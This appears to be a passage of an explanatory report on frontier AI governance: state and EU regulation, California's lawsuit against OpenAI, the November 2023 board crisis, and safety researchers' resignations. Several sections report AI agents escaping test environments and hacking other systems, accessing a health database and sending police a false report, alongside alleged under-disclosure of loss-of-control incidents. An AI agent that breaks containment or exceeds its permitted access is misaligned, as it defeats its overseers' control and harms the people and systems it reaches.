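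Even an honest auditor can be powerless if nobody is required to act on a bad report. OpenAI's internal testers are in much the same position, since they can describe a danger but cannot stop a release. San Francisco Public Press reports that California considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement from SB 53 in the same negotiations that cut the maximum fine for a catastrophic incident from $10 million to $1 million.

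### What Dario Amodei asked Congress to impose

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger rules in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted legislation that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

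The waiting period addresses the problem of the two labs. A lab that waited alone would go two or three months without using its best model to speed up its research, while its rivals used theirs. If every lab has to wait, the order of the race stays roughly the same and safety staff gain time to test. Foreign labs outside the law would still catch up somewhat, so the rule is easiest to defend while the labs it binds have a lead longer than the wait.

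Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a powerful company shapes to suit itself. Any law that a market leader asks for deserves that suspicion, since a company with thousands of employees can absorb inspection costs that would ruin a small competitor. But Amodei's most important proposals would first bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The suspicion would be more justified if the final law put heavy paperwork on small developers and left out the power to block training.

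The proposals also suggest that voluntary restraint may not be enough. Anthropic's chief executive worries about catastrophe, and the company has a trust and a safety mission, but he still wants the government to be able to stop it. An employee who makes the same argument is not contradicting Anthropic's official position.

### California's suit and Europe's powers

Prosecutors can also use laws that were not written for AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company over the Hugging Face break-in. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community.

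Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to allegations in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta blames a culture of putting growth and speed ahead of safety.

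No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Pusateri pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published since the incident and to its stronger safeguards.

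The same month, four advocacy groups brought their own case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies, which answers the complaint about being singled out. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly gained access to an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. Unlike Bonta, the groups are private plaintiffs, who can use this law only if they have lost money or property themselves.

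Bonta wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from them, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, equal to a few minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If the court instead counted each person reached by a misleading statement, as California courts have sometimes done in consumer cases, a million people would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant. The order would matter more than either sum, because it could set requirements for how OpenAI tests its next model, and ignoring it would be contempt of court.

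The case also shows how employees' warnings can help prosecutors. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI staff warning of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Even if such a letter cannot stop a training run, it can later help the state show that a company knew of the danger.

Prosecution is slow compared with the pace of the industry, though. The California Attorney General's office served its subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and Bonta accuses OpenAI of handing over little more than public material and redacted messages in response. By the time he sued, OpenAI had been training a model significantly more powerful than Astra for 11 weeks. A lawsuit over a contained break-in may make the next one less likely, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

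The EU can act earlier. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. At OpenAI's current rate of revenue, a 3% fine would be about $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

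Even that might not deter a company from a release that would earn $3 billion. A fine works only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain. The power to keep a model off the market is a stronger deterrent than a fine because it removes the earnings.

The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, Europe could block the sale of a dangerous model but could not stop a company from running a test in which the model escapes.

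### When the state opposes the safety limits

All these proposals assume that the government wants more caution than the company does, but in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government wanted less. It refused to accept any restrictions on how the military used Claude, including Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

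Anthropic challenged two government designations in court under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

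That reasoning could hurt safety teams well beyond military contracts. A lab that can change, restrict or switch off a model after delivery can respond when it finds a new danger. If being able to do this makes a company an unreliable supplier, a lab that wants government work has a reason to give up that ability.

Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study how nonprofits control companies, attribute part of Anthropic's resistance to its structure. They argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that OpenAI can present a defence contract as income for its Foundation's charitable work, while Anthropic exists mainly to develop AI safely and has no such justification. This is plausible, but Amodei set Anthropic's limits himself, so the dispute doesn't show whether Anthropic's trust would have kept them under a chief executive more willing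 to loosen them.

The dispute is a good reason to be careful about which powers a safety law creates. Amodei has proposed a government power to block training. The executive branch, which punished Anthropic, would probably hold that power and could use it against a company it disliked. The executive branch already leads the work on the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, spoke for the Pentagon in the dispute with Anthropic. Published criteria, an agency with some independence and a quick appeal to a judge would reduce the danger. A law that let officials delay a model but never force a company to remove a safeguard would also help.

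Federal power also limits what the states can do. San Francisco Public Press reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The law was written to cover employees like safety researchers, but a researcher who fears what the military will lawfully do with her lab's model therefore cannot rely on its protection for reporting a catastrophic risk.

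## November 2023: OpenAI's staff against its board

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the clearest case so far of open conflict between a lab's employees, who owned shares, and a board bound to a mission. The directors, staff, Microsoft and investors settled it among themselves in five days, without a decision by any court or regulator.

Much of the evidence about those days emerged later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. Several of the people involved had to describe Sam Altman's dismissal under oath. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and the jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, as Gioino reported. The verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

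### What the directors could do, and why they did it

The board ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. The board's six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors who held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, and the directors didn't need permission from shareholders or Microsoft, which had invested billions. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid witness for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

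Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, he testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He waited until several directors had left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. Then, at the independent directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought they should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

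McCauley testified that Altman had lied and resisted oversight, and that senior leaders had brought the board their own concerns. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Field and Lopatto (2026) add that the main complaint was that Altman had not been candid about his interest in an OpenAI startup fund. Altman partly attributed the dispute to "misunderstandings" and told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

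One complaint did concern safety. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Sutskever, who described the episode in his memo, had heard about it only from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

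After the crisis, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the dismissal came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary implies. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them which safety reviews have taken place, so they can't oversee safety if they don't believe what they hear.

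### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. It gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman was to step down as the board's chair but keep his job, but he resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three others then resigned, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

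McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would go against its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled that she had said this even more directly.

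That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Field and Lopatto report that Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic had raised.

On Sunday night the directors turned Altman away and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. The same day Microsoft promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted to stop the group from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk, according to Courthouse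 News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

The staff letter appeared on Monday, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced it in full. The signers accused the directors of incompetence and of never providing written evidence for their allegations, and objected to Toner's remark about the mission. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and would do so imminently unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned.

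Nearly 500 people had signed the letter when Neowin published it. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97%, The Irish Times reported. Fan and Nguyen give slightly lower figures but almost the same share. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal, but three days after it was announced he signed the letter too and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

The directors were still willing to test whether staff would quit. Investors were exploring lawsuits, and rivals were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Late on Tuesday the board gave in. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not, at first, their board seats. The new board promised an independent review and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.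 He rejoined the board in March 2024, once the review was complete.

### The share sale

This happened a few weeks before many employees expected to be paid for their shares. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had agreed to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, from employees and other holders, according to The Information. The price valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its roughly $28 billion valuation that April, as HRKatha, a human resources news site, reported. If 770 employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each.

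The investors had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The Information reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected no sale or a lower price. At April's valuation, shares worth $1 million in the tender offer would have been worth about $330,000, and the owner would still have needed a buyer to get that in cash. By Saturday night the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back. It went ahead after his return, and employees had until 5 January 2024 to decide whether to sell.

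Microsoft's offer limited what staff could lose. On Monday SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, guessed that Microsoft would replace their "now worthless" OpenAI units with its own shares, in packages of more than $10 million for employees who had been there for several years. Staff would have received those shares over several years, whereas the tender offer promised cash within weeks. For most employees, the best financial outcome was therefore Altman's return to OpenAI, and Microsoft's offer was a fallback if the board refused.

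### Why almost everybody signed

If staff signed the letter to protect their wealth, they should have backed whatever would save the share sale, and those with the most to sell should have been the most eager to sign. The signers did demand the outcome that would save the sale. But 97% of staff signed, so the signers must have included many recent recruits, who presumably had little to sell.

Sutskever's behavior is also hard to explain by money alone. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, which was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to the radio station 97.9 WEVE. His testimony is more believable because he had already put that equity at risk by voting to dismiss Altman. The threat to leave was also financially risky, since a mass exit would have ruined the shares. But that risk is only weak evidence against the wealth explanation, because anyone who thought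 the shares were lost without Altman had little to lose by threatening to leave.

If staff instead thought that Altman's unexplained dismissal endangered the mission, they would probably have asked for reasons and been calmed by a credible inquiry. They did ask. The directors had 52 pages of allegations but, according to the letter, gave staff no written evidence. Nadella could not get clear answers either, and called the board's conduct "amateur city". WilmerHale later found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. An employee who had never heard a complaint about Altman could reasonably have concluded that the board was the bigger danger to OpenAI's work.

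But the letter's signers demanded Altman's return before any inquiry. On Monday Shear promised to investigate the dismissal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), and people kept signing. They were also threatening to take their work to a listed company with no nonprofit above it, which is hard to reconcile with protecting the mission from commercial pressure. A signer who cared about the mission could reply that the threat was meant to make the board give in, so that nobody would have to leave.

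The remaining explanation is that people signed because their colleagues did. If so, the list should have grown quickly once it was long and included people who privately doubted Altman. It grew by about 250 names on Monday alone. Murati signed, although she had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. She later testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever changed sides after staff pressed him all weekend.

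By Monday evening only 23 employees had not signed, and each could expect Altman to notice their missing name if he came back. Even somebody with a very high threshold in Granovetter's sense, who would join only after nearly everyone else had, then had good reason to sign. But imitation can't explain the people who signed first, or the researchers who resigned on Friday, two days before Microsoft promised anybody a job. A letter that everyone hears about on the same morning will gather names quickly even if each person decides independently.

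Employees probably signed for a mixture of reasons. Some hundreds probably signed early out of loyalty to Altman or sincere alarm at the board, and the share sale gave most of them a further reason. After that, staying off the list became riskier than signing it. Throughout, the board's silence left anyone who doubted Altman with nothing to say to colleagues. The order in which people signed, and how many shares each held, would help show how much each motive contributed.

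### Why a valid legal power failed

The directors kept the legal right to dismiss Altman but could no longer run the company without him. If just a third of the signers had quit as they had threatened, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people at once, including many of its leaders.

A mass exit would not have stopped the work either, because the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, where OpenAI's board had no authority. This was the weakness in Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever said this could be true in extreme circumstances but was not true in November 2023. Destroying a lab makes the world safer only if its work stops or passes to more careful people. The talks with Anthropic might have put the work in more careful hands, but given Microsoft's offer, much of the staff would probably have gone to Microsoft instead. A board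 that cared only about safety therefore had a good reason to give in.

The directors also weakened their own position unnecessarily. Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors had reason to keep the dismissal secret beforehand, since Altman could have organised against them, but they didn't need to say so little afterwards. They could have published a few well-checked examples on Friday. They might also have waited until the share sale closed, which would have weakened the financial motive to oppose them, though Altman might have found out in the meantime.

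The result fits Fried and Reiter's view that the guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman kept his job, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

OpenAI's employees forced the board to restore their chief executive by threatening to leave together, even though the board had formal control of the company. They might not be able to use the same threat to delay a dangerous model, because much of its force came from Microsoft's offer to hire them, and Microsoft wanted the work to continue. Rival labs would probably hire people who quit over a release, but they would want them to build competing models. OpenAI also has thousands of employees now, and no company could easily promise jobs to all of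 them over a weekend.

Staff who want a delay would be much more likely to get one if the board supported them. In 2023 the directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but in practice the employees could decide whether his removal lasted. If even half the staff had backed the directors, OpenAI could probably have kept going without him.

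## Departures over safety and what they changed

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff won their demand by threatening to leave together, and almost none of them had to go. Employees worried about catastrophic risk have mostly resigned one at a time, without first saying what would make them stay. They can speak more freely after leaving, but they no longer test models or see the results. Their resignations therefore change what a lab does only if someone who still has power responds.

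### Who left, and what they said

The people in the first table said they left at least partly because of catastrophic risk or how their company handled it.

| Person and role | Company and date | Reason, in their words | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of research, and colleagues | OpenAI, 2020–21 | "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision" | Founded Anthropic |
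| Geoffrey Hinton, researcher | Google, May 2023 | "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" | Independent speaker |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | OpenAI, April 2024 | "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" | Founded a forecasting nonprofit |
| Jan Leike, head of alignment | OpenAI, May 2024 | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | Anthropic |
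| Miles Brundage, senior adviser on AGI readiness | OpenAI, October 2024 | "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me" | Founded an institute for AI audits |
| Mrinank Sharma, safeguards research lead | Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | Planned to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon, researcher | Anthropic, September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | Left the industry |
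| David Robinson, head of transparency work on safety | OpenAI, October 2026 | "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" | None reported |

Of these departures, Leike's is the most clearly about safety. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint on the day he made it. Sharma's farewell letter also mentioned biological weapons and other world crises, along with pressure inside Anthropic to set aside what really matters, according to heise online's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger*. Amodei explained his departure to the podcaster Lex Fridman years later, while running a rival company.

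Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described Brundage as a long-serving researcher who led a team on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Brundage wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he left mainly because he wanted to publish freely and thought he could do more from outside OpenAI.

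The second table lists people who left over something else, or who gave no safety reason.

| Person and role | Company and date | What they said | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | OpenAI, May 2024 | Called the company's progress "miraculous" | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| John Schulman, co-founder | OpenAI, August 2024 | Wanted to focus on alignment, but did not blame OpenAI | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
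| Zoë Hitzig, researcher | OpenAI, February 2026 | Objected to advertising in ChatGPT | None reported |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, robotics | OpenAI, March 2026 | Left on "principle" over the Pentagon deal | None reported |
| Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | OpenAI, July 2026 | No safety complaint reported | None reported |
| Sofia Liguori, research engineer | Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Objected to the Pentagon contract | None reported |

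Sutskever's departure is the hardest to classify. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, places it among disputes over how much priority OpenAI gave to safety. He had voted to dismiss Altman, and he later founded a company devoted entirely to safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But his farewell message praised OpenAI, according to *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界. Safety may well have been his reason for leaving, but he didn't say so at the time.

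Heidecke's reason for leaving is also unclear. He left as OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new job combined research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). He may have resigned because he valued an independent safety team, or because his own job had shrunk.

Hitzig and Kalinowski publicly explained why they resigned, but neither gave catastrophic risk as the main reason. Hitzig gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, which 10News' *AI safety shake-up* covered together with Sharma's departure. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported Kalinowski's. Counting these resignations as warnings about extinction would exaggerate how many people have resigned over that risk.

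The Decoder reported that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks. In autumn 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three more researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). OpenAI may have had good grounds in every case, but colleagues who see safety researchers lose their jobs over what they shared are likely to be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

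Three people who did quite different work at OpenAI, including Brundage, have complained about limits on publishing research. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI's risks, and of the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that an economics researcher later left with a similar accusation. OpenAI denied it and said it had expanded its economic research. The complaint is more convincing from three people than from one, and limits on publishing would give researchers a reason to leave, because publishing is one of the main ways they can object while staying.

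### How many leave quietly

People leave technology companies all the time, as Tech Brew (2026) points out, so a list of resignations is hard to interpret without a normal departure rate for comparison. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for two years and OpenAI kept 67%. If the same share leaves each year, about 11% of recruits leave Anthropic annually and about 18% leave OpenAI.

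A company with 10,000 employees and an 18% attrition rate loses about 1,800 people a year. The tables list four people who left OpenAI in 2026. Nearly everyone who leaves gives no public explanation, and most probably have ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a new baby. But some may share Leike's concerns and prefer not to say so. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also gave departing employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

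The best sign that safety staff left unusually fast is a count from Kokotajlo. He told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety, and that departures over the previous several months had left about 16. At an attrition rate of 18% a year, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, not 14 in several months. But this is one critic's count of a loosely defined group, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. OpenAI did not comment.

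Robinson said that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI has grown more than tenfold since late 2023, when he already worked there, so over 90% of the staff would have joined after him even if nobody had ever left. His remark is therefore not evidence of high turnover.

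### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who speak cautiously to the press admit their fear in private.

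His argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

Nor did he accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse. He told the reporters of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what came next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. So his resignation is good evidence of what some staff believe and how they reason, but only a forecast of what commercial pressure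 will do. (The company had already loosened one commitment. It had dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).)

Coxon's case doesn't fit well with critics' claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract rules that favour the market leaders. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any of their shares are theirs to keep, and he left after four, so he gave up all of his. He kept his OpenAI shares, but a slowdown across the industry would probably lower their value too.

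Colleagues' response was more unusual than the resignation. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. He replied publicly, "Jacob is correct here," and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that extinction or something as bad could happen in the next few years. He wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reported. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

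It is harder for a company to dismiss the people who lead its alignment research as disgruntled or badly informed than to dismiss one person who leaves. Hubinger and Marks also had more to lose than Coxon because they still worked at the company. They may have risked little, since its chief executive says similar things, but saying "we have no plan" seems unlikely to help promote a share listing.

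They agreed with Coxon about the danger, but not necessarily about what to do. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, while Coxon thinks it is acting irresponsibly. People who put similar odds on disaster can therefore disagree about whether to work there, depending mainly on whether they expect the next lab to do worse.

More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million views in 2024, and Sharma's about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of the difference. Americans had turned against data centres early in 2026, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build them rapidly. He also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread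 a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's.

### What happened afterwards

It is easy to list what followed each resignation and much harder to show that the resignation caused it.

The departure of Amodei and his colleagues from OpenAI had the largest effect, because Anthropic would not exist if they had stayed. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement had the second largest, because it helped to expose the agreement, which OpenAI then dropped. The publicity was almost certainly the cause, since OpenAI had shown no sign of dropping the agreement before.

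After Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI broke up the team they had led, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Their exit probably made that easier. Eleven days after Leike posted his criticism of the company, OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee, initially with Altman as a member. The criticism may have led the board to act sooner, but the scandal over exit agreements had broken in the same fortnight, and OpenAI announced the committee together with the news that it had started training its next frontier model. Nobody outside the board can say which of these mattered most.

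The policy researcher Gretchen Krueger resigned in the same month and suggested that the company was sowing division among its staff (Fortune, 2024). Rosie Campbell left that autumn. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* linked a run of departures, including hers, to changes in OpenAI's culture and too little investment in safety. The resignations alone do not seem to have changed the company's priorities, since Robinson was making much the same complaint two years later.

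Brundage's new institute promotes independent audits, and six companies have since promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. He may have helped make the idea respectable, but many others had argued for it, and the Hugging Face breach gave the government a more urgent reason.

Coxon's post drew attention. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours, and a British Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Within a week, the heads of several frontier labs were calling for a slowdown, which increased public attention further, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

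However, much of this had started before he resigned. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had given a warning a few days earlier, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Anthropic had also recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon probably made it easier for politicians and executives to say such things, and harder to say nothing. There is no sign that either company delayed a model because of him.

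Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that fixing problems after each launch "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted labs to have layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. According to LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026), he also thought that new rules would not be enough without a change in Silicon Valley's culture.

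OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, the company had shelved the launch of a new version of Astra that same week after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Robinson's essay appeared too late to have caused that decision, and the Hugging Face breach is a more likely reason for the other changes.

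### What former employees did together

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees tried to influence the company's plan for a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Twelve of them asked the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief accusing the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. Less than two weeks later, nine former employees joined Geoffrey Hinton and other experts in signing an open letter, with more than 30 signatories, that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Kokotajlo and Krueger supported both the brief and the letter.

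The letter went to officials with leverage over OpenAI, which needed both attorneys general to approve its restructuring and had to finish it by the end of the year to receive the whole of a $40 billion investment. The former employees could also explain, from experience, why staff had trusted the nonprofit's control. OpenAI replied that some of them now worked at Anthropic, although none of the former employees who signed the letter did. The reply shows that when employees leave for a rival, anything they say afterwards can look like marketing.

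On 5 May, 12 days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, which it said it had decided after talking to civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. A coalition of Californian charities and unions had also complained, and Musk was suing, so the former employees were only partly responsible. But this is still the best example of former employees helping to change a major decision about how a lab is run.

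Here, as in Kokotajlo's success, former staff objected to a particular document or plan, and somebody could penalize the company for ignoring them. Coxon reached a far larger audience with a general warning, but it is much harder to identify anything a lab did differently as a result.

### Selection by exit

Turnover alone can shrink the group that would support a delay. A hypothetical lab of 100 people helps show what could prevent this. At the start, 30 are strongly concerned about catastrophic risk. Each year, 20% of the concerned employees and 5% of the others leave. The lab replaces everyone who leaves, and 10% of the replacements are concerned.

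In the first year, 6 concerned people and 3.5 others leave. About 1 of the 9.5 recruits is concerned, so the lab ends the year with roughly 25 concerned people. If C is the number at the start of a year, the number at the end is 0.815C + 0.5. That gives about 21 after two years and 17 after three. If nothing else changed, the number of concerned people would eventually settle at about 3.

After three years, the share of worried employees had fallen by more than 40%, so a manager who surveyed the staff then might wrongly conclude that the company had reassured them. An employee who would sign a protest only after 20 colleagues had signed could have found enough willing signers at the start, but not three years later.

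Preventing this through hiring would be difficult. To keep 30 concerned employees, the lab would have to replace the 6 who left in the first year with 6 others, so 63% of its recruits would have to be concerned. Persuading concerned employees to stay would help more. If they left at the same 5% rate as everyone else, the lab would still have about 27 after three years, even with the same recruits.

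The example leaves out people who become concerned because of what they see at work. If 5% of the unconcerned who stayed became concerned each year, there would be about 26 concerned people after three years instead of 17. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic, where Marks says that more senior people are more concerned. The labs could settle the matter by asking staff the same anonymous question every year and comparing the answers of those who later left with those of people who stayed.

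### Leaving or staying

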